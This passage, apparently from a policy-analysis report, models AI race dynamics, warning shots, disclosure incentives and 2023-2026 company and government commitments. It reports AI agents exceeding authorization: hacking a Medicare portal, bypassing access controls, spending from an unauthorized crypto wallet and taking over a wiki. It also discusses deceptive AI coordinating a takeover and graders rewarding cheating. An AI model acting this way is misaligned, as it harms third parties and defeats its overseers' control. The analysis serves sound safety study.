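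A rival outside the agreement can also limit how long the others can wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right, China would soon catch up with American companies that agreed to slow down only among themselves, and it might not slow down with them. He concludes that the slowdown probably requires international coordination.

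In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do. Real firms have to pay for much of the safety research themselves, and each may prefer to rely on the other's. They may also use the safety gains to go faster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, requiring three racing labs to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5% leads them to raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. If the labs coordinated on capability research, the same safety spending would lower it to 4%.

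Lifland mentions that AI companies plan to use AI to speed up safety research, though he calls the plans nebulous. If stronger systems made that research much faster, a pause would slow both the threshold and the frontier, and waiting would improve safety less than it does in the model.

The firms also agree on where the threshold is and how dangerous crossing it would be. Suppose instead that one firm estimates the hazard rate at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. The firm with the lower estimate expects a higher payoff from racing than from pacing whatever its rival does, so it races. The other firm would prefer that both pace, but if the two are level, it has to race too.

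Finally, nobody can win the race in this model. Suppose that each year of racing also has a 3.3% chance of giving one of two level firms a final prize and leaving the other with nothing, and that each firm is equally likely to win. At a hazard rate of 3% and a discount rate of 10% a year, pacing then fails if the prize is worth more than about 34 times a firm's annual profit at the time. The prize doesn't have to be enormous, since pacing for ever is itself worth 12 times annual profit at the start.

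### Getting from racing to pacing

Between the two cutoffs, the firms can't determine from theory which equilibrium to expect. Firms that are already racing would need some reason to believe that a slowdown will lead to pacing.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which one company stops capability research on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if others don't follow. The option to resume makes this different from the permanent stop in *Racing to Ruin*.

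In the pacing model, a leader may lose little if such a trial fails. At a hazard rate of 0.9, a leader on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 gets 0.345 if it never slows down. It gets 0.370 if it waits and the rival then paces too, and 0.340 if the rival races on and the leader has to resume. Waiting is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will pace. With a lead of 0.01, a chance of just over 1% is enough, because the rival catches up quickly and the leader has little to lose.

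The trial is riskier if the leader is already above the threshold, because the danger continues while it waits. A firm that is level with its rival can't gain even a short period of safety by slowing down alone.

The leader must also judge whether its rival is responding. At first, a follower in the pacing profile looks exactly like one that will never stop, because both race until they catch up. Irving similarly writes that conditional pauses require companies to act on ambiguous evidence and game-theoretic reasoning, which they tend not to do.

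## Warning shots and shared warnings

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could change beliefs about how dangerous AI is. In the earlier Bayesian example, one incident was enough to make two developers prefer mutual restraint, as long as both knew about it. Many people hope for something similar in the real race. But a developer may also find the danger in its own tests and warn its rivals, who will then wonder about its motives.

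### What counts, and whether to expect one

Researchers use the term "warning shot" for very different events. In a 2020 forum debate about AI takeoff, one participant counted a game-playing system that drove its boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, because it showed the danger of rewarding the wrong thing. Another required at least a death or the loss of millions of dollars. A third required obvious harm in the world from a deployed system, which rules out deception found in a laboratory. Under the strictest standard, an AI had to try to take over the world and fail.

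The debate began with the claim that deceptive AI would give no warning. Advanced systems might be homogeneous, meaning most are copies or close relatives of one another. If the first one is deceptive and training fails to reveal it, the rest are probably deceptive too, and they can wait to act together until nobody can undo the result. This could happen even if their abilities grow gradually. Similarly, a ship's crew may grow discontented gradually, but mutinous sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may never get a warning from a failed mutiny.

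An opponent of this view expected smaller failures to come first. Assuming no sudden jumps and no earlier solution to the problem, he gave a 95% chance of incidents with minor damage, a 60% chance of a very damaging incident that makes huge news, and a 20% chance of a failed takeover. The two sides disagreed more about the effects of these events than about the events themselves. One thought that anything short of a failed takeover would make people only moderately more careful, while the other expected them to become much more careful.

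A later argument for expecting failed attempts resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Suppose a hundred AI systems each have a 5% chance of taking over, and each would try only if it estimated its chance at above 50%. Only systems that badly misjudge their chances will try, and 95% of those attempts will fail. If the systems are copies, however, they share the misjudgement and may all try at once. Good monitoring could also postpone the first attempt until the systems are much more capable and therefore more likely to succeed.

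The forum post *Preparing for a warning shot* gives two more reasons to expect visible failures. Developers often retrain and replace their systems, so a system that expects to lose its current aims may make a clumsy attempt while it still can. Today's systems are also very good at some tasks and weak at others, which makes a flawless plan less likely.

### From an event to restraint

An event leads to restraint only if developers see it, believe it, conclude that their own systems could do the same, and find restraint worthwhile given what they expect their rivals to do. If each step has a 70% chance of happening given the previous ones, the event leads to restraint only 24% of the time.

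Small incidents can even make the later steps harder. *The Lemoine Effect*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI systems have already tried to deceive people and to escape, but in unimpressive ways that threatened nobody, and researchers got used to it. A very severe event might not help either. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a pandemic that someone started with the help of AI could keep governments too busy to regulate AI while hardly slowing AI research.

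Warning shots work best when everybody sees them at the same time. Suppose an incident convinces both developers in the earlier table that racing alone is worth only 2, not 5. They are then in a stag hunt, where each prefers restraint if it is at least 50% sure that the other will hold back. Both can hold back if each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other drew the same conclusion, but both race if each puts that chance at only 40%, even though the incident convinced them both. A public event raises this estimate because each developer knows that the other saw it, and knows that the other knows this too.

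Nuclear arms control offers some support. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected the conditions and had its own bomb by 1949. As the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* recounts, effective treaties came only after two decades of escalation and a near-miss in the Cuban Missile Crisis. The crisis frightened both governments at once, and each could see that the other was frightened. It probably didn't teach them anything new about how destructive the bombs were, since both had understood the stakes since 1946.

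By then, however, neither superpower could gain a decisive advantage by building more weapons, and each could expect to survive if nobody attacked. That differs from a race in which both rivals expect to lose everything by coming second. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that a shock is useful mainly when people were already worried and had prepared a response.

### A worse disaster in Tan's race

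Tan gives three examples of possible warning shots: a trading agent that sets off a global market crash to maximize its returns, a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid, and a group that uses open models to make a new pathogen. Such events would show that disaster is possible. But the harm from a disaster cancels out in his preemption model, so a higher estimate of that harm doesn't change the advantage of going first.

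A warning shot could also lower the estimated chance that AGI will be safe, which would reduce the advantage of going first. With the earlier numbers (a value of 100, a deployment cost of 10 and nothing for the follower), going first is worth 70 more than following if that chance is 80%. If an accident lowers the estimate to 50%, the advantage falls to 40. It disappears only if the estimate falls to 10%, so each country would still want to go first after an accident that would alarm most people.

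It matters more whose system fails. If A has the accident, B may lower its safety estimate for A's AGI to 70% but keep the estimate for its own AGI at 80%. B then has the saviour premium from the earlier example, an extra 50 for going first when a disaster means a loss of 500. If A agrees with B's estimates, going first is worth only 10 to A instead of 70. The accident therefore slows A and speeds up B. If each country thinks its own safety work is better than the other's, Tan expects a warning shot to accelerate both.

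This is why the third step in the chain matters. If B treats A's accident as evidence about AI in general, B lowers both estimates equally and has no extra reason to hurry.

Tan allows one exception, for a warning shot severe enough to make governments change the payoffs through the deposits or prize-sharing he recommends. This is a large exception, because people who put their hopes in warning shots mostly expect them to work by prompting governments to act.

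His prediction also assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If both countries can still hold back, as in Abraham and colleagues' model, a warning shot that raises expected harm enough makes mutual restraint possible, though not certain.

### Warnings that a rival suspects

If only one developer has seen the evidence, its rivals may suspect that it is exaggerating to slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, studies two labs that each have a private early warning system, such as a set of tests for dangerous abilities. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

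The first result is a "hysteresis trap", in which labs wait for too high a level of risk before acting because they fear losing their place in the race. Suppose a lab spends 10 on a safety project that saves it 100 if the danger is real, but loses another 30 by falling behind if its rival doesn't do the same. Both labs gain from acting together once the danger is more than 10% likely, but a lab that expects to act alone waits until it is more than 40% likely. So even if a warning convinces both labs that the danger is 30% likely, neither may act.

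The second result is that labs destroy trust in shared evidence when they disclose it selectively to make a warning look worse. For example, a dangerous system might set off an alarm in half of all tests, and a safe system in 10% of them. If A announces one test in advance and the alarm goes off, B should raise its estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous from 50% to 83%. But if B suspects that A ran ten tests and is showing it only one that set off the alarm, it should raise its estimate only to 61%, because even a safe system sets off at least one alarm in ten tests about 65% of the time.

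The paper's remedy is for rivals to come close to verifying the evidence themselves. In the example, if B could pick one of the ten tests and see its result, an alarm would again raise B's estimate to 83%. This is hard to arrange when the leader is far ahead, because a laggard may have no system on which to repeat the tests and the leader won't want to hand over its own. An outside evaluator could choose the tests instead, if both labs trusted it.

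Developers already worry about such suspicion. In July 2026, OpenAI reported problems with a misaligned internal model serious enough that it took the model offline while building new safeguards. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that the company kept the report off its official account because it might look like self-promotional hype.

### Warnings that reveal progress

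A rival that fully believes a warning may still speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a lab that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability. The lab can stay silent or publish a warning, which takes resources to prepare. The warning helps outsiders defend themselves, for example by fixing vulnerable software. A rival then chooses whether to keep its planned pace or speed up.

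The warning confirms the danger to the rival, which makes hurrying riskier. But it also suggests that the sender is ahead, because advanced labs find dangerous abilities more often than others do, and that makes catching up more valuable.

In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the labs that find a danger are advanced. If every lab that found a danger published a warning, a rival would gain by accelerating after each one, because accelerating benefits the rival whenever it thinks the sender is more than 60% likely to be advanced. But an advanced lab loses 3 if the rival accelerates, while a less advanced lab loses 1. Advanced labs therefore keep quiet more often, so a voluntary warning is weaker evidence that the sender is advanced than it would be if every lab published.

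If the rival never accelerated, advanced labs would warn as often as the others, and the rival would gain by accelerating. If it always accelerated, so many advanced labs would stay silent that chasing the labs that did warn wouldn't be worthwhile, unless the reward for warning was very large. In equilibrium, the rival accelerates just often enough to keep its estimate at 60%.

The next table shows the effect of paying labs to publish warnings. In the example, responding to a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that accelerates raises it by 4.

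| Reward for a warning | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Rival accelerates after a warning | Accidents per 100,000 projects, compared with no warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | 20 fewer |
| 1.7 | 11% | 17.5% | 37.5% | 39 fewer |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | 24 fewer |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | 77 more |

(The second and third columns count only labs that have found a danger.)

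A larger reward produces more warnings, but each one is more likely to speed up the rival, so a small reward is best in this example. Without any reward, voluntary warnings always make accidents less likely in the model. A lab then gives something up to warn and gains only by preventing an accident that would also hurt it, so it warns only if it expects the warning to reduce the risk on balance. This is no longer guaranteed if the lab also benefits from the publicity.

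Ding's main remedy is a confidential channel to the people who can reduce the danger. Suppose labs have such a channel in the example with a reward of 3.25, but it reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so a confidential report lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3. About a third of the advanced labs that report a danger then do so confidentially. A public warning now makes the rival accelerate only 8% of the time, and there are 159 fewer accidents per 100,000 projects.

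The channel works because it lets advanced labs avoid provoking the rival while giving up little. If the rival accelerated more than 8% of the time, all advanced labs would use the channel, and a public warning would no longer indicate progress worth racing to match.

But the rival in this model can't go slower than it had planned, so we can't use the model to judge whether a warning might lead to restraint. Confidential reports also withhold evidence that could have persuaded the rival to be careful. This conflicts with the remedy in *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, which brings rivals closer to the evidence. Secrecy is better when outsiders can fix the flaw, but rivals need to know about a danger that developers can only avoid by slowing down.

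The progress effect also reverses when the sender's lead is too large for anyone to catch up. The news then discourages the rival instead of speeding it up.

Ding's real-world example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and helped defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing". We can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans, and Anthropic also published benchmark results, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the warning. Ding has better evidence that signs of progress can spur a rival. OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing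 rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### The agent incidents of 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents did things that nobody had authorized. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one case, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. In both cases, the model questioned in its written reasoning whether it should be doing this, then went ahead.

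The best-documented case is the breach of an Australian portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent hacked into the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
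|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent hacks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

The first step in the chain, learning of the event, therefore took OpenAI almost two months and the Australian leadership three months. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It said it had no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

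It was sometimes unclear whether an event should be reported. After outsiders revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, the company said it had considered the incident similar to cases of misalignment it had already shared. It added that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI then set up a disclosure framework and published the first six reports under it in September (Forlini 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

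Other developers have reason to think the same could happen to them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation group METR, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's recent reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These numbers depend on how much each company publishes, so they don't show whose agents misbehave more. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

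### What changed, and what didn't

OpenAI says it has strengthened its security controls, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. It also says it has improved its automated grading. In the hospital data case, the automated grader didn't consistently flag the problem. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thinks such graders may have rewarded successful cheating in earlier training.

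Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticized OpenAI's response when the government made the breach public (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Within days, the government was considering mandatory breach reporting as part of new AI laws from 2027, and *Australia steps up response to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions stricter oversight of data centres. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Under these, it is to consider mandatory, time-bound reports of misaligned behaviour and options for a new "failure to prevent" offence (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). It also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

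The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* treats the breach as a warning about more than one company and examines whether the government is prepared for AI risks in general.

The European Union's AI Act already required providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki, but wouldn't say when. No American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents (Fortune, 2026). After an earlier hack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer.

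These measures cover testing, security and reporting. They could help with the first two steps, because governments would learn of incidents sooner and wouldn't have to rely on what developers choose to reveal. None of them limits how fast developers may advance. The day after the Commission's confirmation, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quotes him as saying that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. This is almost exactly the reasoning in Tan's model, where the rival continues regardless and the loser gets nothing.

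But one official's reasoning doesn't show that Tan's model explains the race. The incidents did little visible damage, so they may have barely changed anyone's estimate of how bad a disaster would be. If so, they didn't test Tan's claim that a higher estimate makes no difference. The labs in the early-warning model would also have carried on, each waiting for the other to act first. So would the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model if they thought the hazard rate was still below the lower cutoff. Or governments may just need more time, since Australia's law isn't due until 2027.

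The incidents are an even poorer test of Ding's model. Outsiders exposed the wiki case, and OpenAI published many others under public pressure, so these weren't voluntary warnings. Rivals may also learn little about OpenAI's progress from an agent that hacks a website.

A better test would compare what rivals did after a warning with what they had planned before it. Ding suggests checking the dates of their actions against existing schedules for computing and deployment, and separating faster capability research from purely defensive measures. An oversight body would also need confidential records of all labs' safety evaluations, including unpublished ones, to find out which warnings labs withhold.

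## What AI companies and governments did between 2023 and 2026

In the dynamic models, competitors hold back without a binding agreement only if they observe each other's conduct, find each other's promises and threats credible, respond in kind when others slow down or speed up, and look far enough ahead for later rounds to matter. Since 2023, AI companies have tried to create some of these conditions, with little help from governments.

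### Promises to pause

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI that year, signed it, as Grech recalls in *Dario Is Right* (2026). No leading lab stopped. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

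Several AI companies promised to stop developing AI systems if certain dangers appeared. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In December 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a system if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

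Naming a threshold in advance makes a company's promise slightly more credible, because outsiders can later check whether the company kept it. But each company chose its own threshold, ran most of the tests and could rewrite its policy without forfeiting a deposit. The promises also didn't depend on what rivals did, so they gave rivals no reason to hold back.

Later versions of the frameworks did depend on rivals, but only to allow weaker safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, since its own contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't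 add meaningfully to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

These clauses are a kind of matching response, but unlike a trigger strategy, they hardly deter anyone, because a careless developer loses little when a careful one relaxes its safeguards. Anthropic's reasoning also resembles the assumption in Abraham and colleagues' model that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues describe but wouldn't stop it.

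### Davos, and a promise withdrawn

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if everybody else joined. Amodei also said he would prefer slower progress, but thought an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if China couldn't buy advanced chips.

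Both men described a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to. Saying so in public may help rivals expect their cooperation to be matched. But it is weak evidence of what either man's company would do, because a company that planned to exploit its rivals' cooperation would say the same thing.

A month later, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. In its new policy, the company argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. According to *Time*, the company still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Critics saw the decision to drop the commitment as a retreat, and the organisers of a November 2026 statement that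 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited it among their reasons.

Anthropic's argument is consistent with the pacing model, in which only a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. The promise it reportedly kept covers the case in which its restraint would do the most good. But the 2023 promise was valuable only if Anthropic would keep it once doing so became difficult, and Anthropic withdrew it as that moment approached. Rivals will probably give less weight to its next promise as a result.

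### Employees and chief executives ask for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies were close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of frontier AI development. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

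The statement committed no company to anything. Its signers wanted tools that would let competitors slow down together, so it mainly concerns observation and matching responses. The statement itself may also have helped. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Rivals who all want restraint need such knowledge to act on that wish, as they do after a warning shot.

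On September 12, Amodei went further and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. If he is right, companies have few rounds left in which to build trust.

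Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
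- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step improves observation, and the other two would create matching responses. Anthropic could take the first step alone because it doesn't require any company to slow down.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Grech reports that Musk replied, "Dario is right". Altman's reply is the best example in this period of one company matching another's safety commitment without an agreement, although the commitment concerned openness rather than speed.

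Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting companies regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A leader's call for a joint slowdown is a poor signal of good intentions, because the slowdown would preserve its lead whatever its motives. Opening the company to evaluators is a better signal, because a company that plans to cheat has more to lose from it than one that doesn't. In Kydd's model, a gesture must meet this condition to be reassuring.

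### Washington and Beijing respond

Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed calls for an AI slowdown. On September 14, President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering". ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) adds that in China the calls looked like an American attempt to stay ahead.

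Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington ten days later. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and the White House announced a follow-up exchange for November. The channel could improve observation by helping each government learn of the other's accidents sooner. Neither government learns from it how capable the other's systems are or how fast they are improving.

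As Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States would not put the brakes on AI and should not cooperate with China on it. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader behaves this way when its lead is too large for a deal. The exception in the model is a leader that keeps sharing because it fears the laggard's accidents, but this can't apply to Trump, who compared the danger to a hoax.

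His view of the prize matters too, because even a patient government has a short time horizon if it believes the prize is decisive. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

Presidents Trump and Xi repeated their positions in November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, as Castillo and Kurtenbach report in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026). Xi's words commit China to little, and Chinese officials had rejected a slowdown two months earlier.

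### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it too, and have a board committee oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

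The accord sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI and no penalty for breaking it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". According to the text, the companies' steps might later become law.

Outside audits could help companies observe their rivals, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. If the auditor reports only to the company's own board, rivals learn nothing that would let them respond. The regular meetings may be more useful, because competitors could compare what they are doing. However, an agreement among them to develop more slowly could raise antitrust concerns.

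### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic carried out its September commitment on October 15, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

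Fudenberg and Koh recommend nearly the same thing as a way to shorten the detection lag. How much this shortens the lag depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish and when. If OpenAI delays a report by three months, its rivals' detection lag is at least three months.

METR's presence in both companies is an advantage because both can respond to the same public reports, much as the firms in Green and Porter's model respond to the same market price.

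However, the evaluators mainly check safety practices and commitments. Neither company has committed to a particular speed, so the evaluators have no speed limit to verify.

### Has anyone slowed down?

There is no good public evidence that any company has slowed its AI development. ABC News reported that Amodei had announced a slowdown and that Altman had "dialed back" OpenAI's development, but the only support it linked to was an essay by Amodei and a social media post by Altman. Altman wrote that competitive pressure from other American companies shouldn't justify recklessness. Amodei argued for pacing and said explicitly that this doesn't mean halting training.

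Other signs are mixed. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented many new products, including a personal assistant designed to act more independently. Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu writes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Staying private might lengthen OpenAI's time horizon by sparing it from reporting quarterly results, but investors who put in that much money will expect growth.

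New products don't prove that a company is racing either. During the kind of pause Irving defends, a company might release more products than before, since some of its researchers would move to product work. Better evidence would be the share of its computing power a company uses to make its models more capable, or whether it has postponed a training run. Evaluators with inside access could check both.

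### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much a binding limit on speed would lengthen the "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all of them to maximize their joint payoff, they take 69 months. The model also shows that one lab achieves little by slowing down alone.

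Labs have a reason to slow down because safety knowledge grows with time. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to danger at that level. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, where cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. This value is high when labs race and falls as they slow down.

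Each lab slows down until the value of a month has fallen to a hurdle, which depends on what the lab gains from speed. If there are *N* labs, the hurdle for a racing lab is

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner of a commercial prize, and *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning it. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *π* = 0.5 and *κ* = 0.075, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month.

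Under a common rule, the hurdle is only *r*, or 0.25%. No lab can gain a head start, so the prize gives no reason to hurry. The rule also reflects the danger to all three labs, whereas a racing lab counts only the third of its research's added danger that it bears itself.

The next table removes these two causes one at a time. (The 37 months come from the model's formula for arrival dates.)

| Situation | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
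|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for being early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | n/a | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the prize for speed closes 91% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between the race and the common rule. But if each lab already counts all the danger it adds, removing the prize closes only the remaining 39%. The prize and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives its reasons to hurry three times as much weight, which raises the hurdle from 2.75% to 8.25%. Averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed, the prize accounts for about 65% of the gap.

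### Why the accord doesn't slow Gan's labs

The accord doesn't change any of the terms in the hurdle. Each lab still chooses its own research share and gains as much from a head start as it did before, so it keeps racing in the same way.

Audits could still improve safety work, but the labs would again use part of the gain to go faster. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

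Li Gan adds that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold either, because each lab would gain by breaking it. This conclusion depends on the labs choosing one research share for the whole period, as in a one-shot game. If labs could see a rival speed up and respond at once, a lab that broke the pledge would soon be back in the race. It would have much to lose, because by the model's formulas each lab's expected value at the start is about 3.3 times as high under the common rule as in the race. Gan lists dynamic strategies and observable leads among the things that could change the results. The accord may therefore do more than the model predicts if its meetings and audits make such responses possible, but it doesn't require labs to respond.

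Labs in the model would also slow to the common pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the whole industry. Each lab would therefore weigh all the danger against all the benefit. In reality, companies would publish late and keep some findings private. The model also leaves out the benefit to foreign rivals.

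### How far to trust the numbers

Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses *κ* so that this is the equilibrium. The model can show what might explain such a race, but it is not independent evidence that labs race this hard.

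The 69-month takeoff period is a calculated result, and it is sensitive to the assumed chance of catastrophe in a race. If that chance is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule's research share rises to 0.72%, and the same formula gives a takeoff period of about 48 months. The average contribution of the prize then falls from 65% to 44%.

The calibration fails if the chance is below about 12%, because the other reasons to hurry already push labs to spend more than half their computing power on research, whatever the value of *κ*. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these don't assume a full-speed takeoff. The calibration also fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, and the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months.

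The common rule is also close to a complete halt in capability research. It takes only 69 months because computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. By the end, the industry would have almost 3,000 times its initial computing power, and it's hard to see who would pay for that while capability research had nearly stopped.

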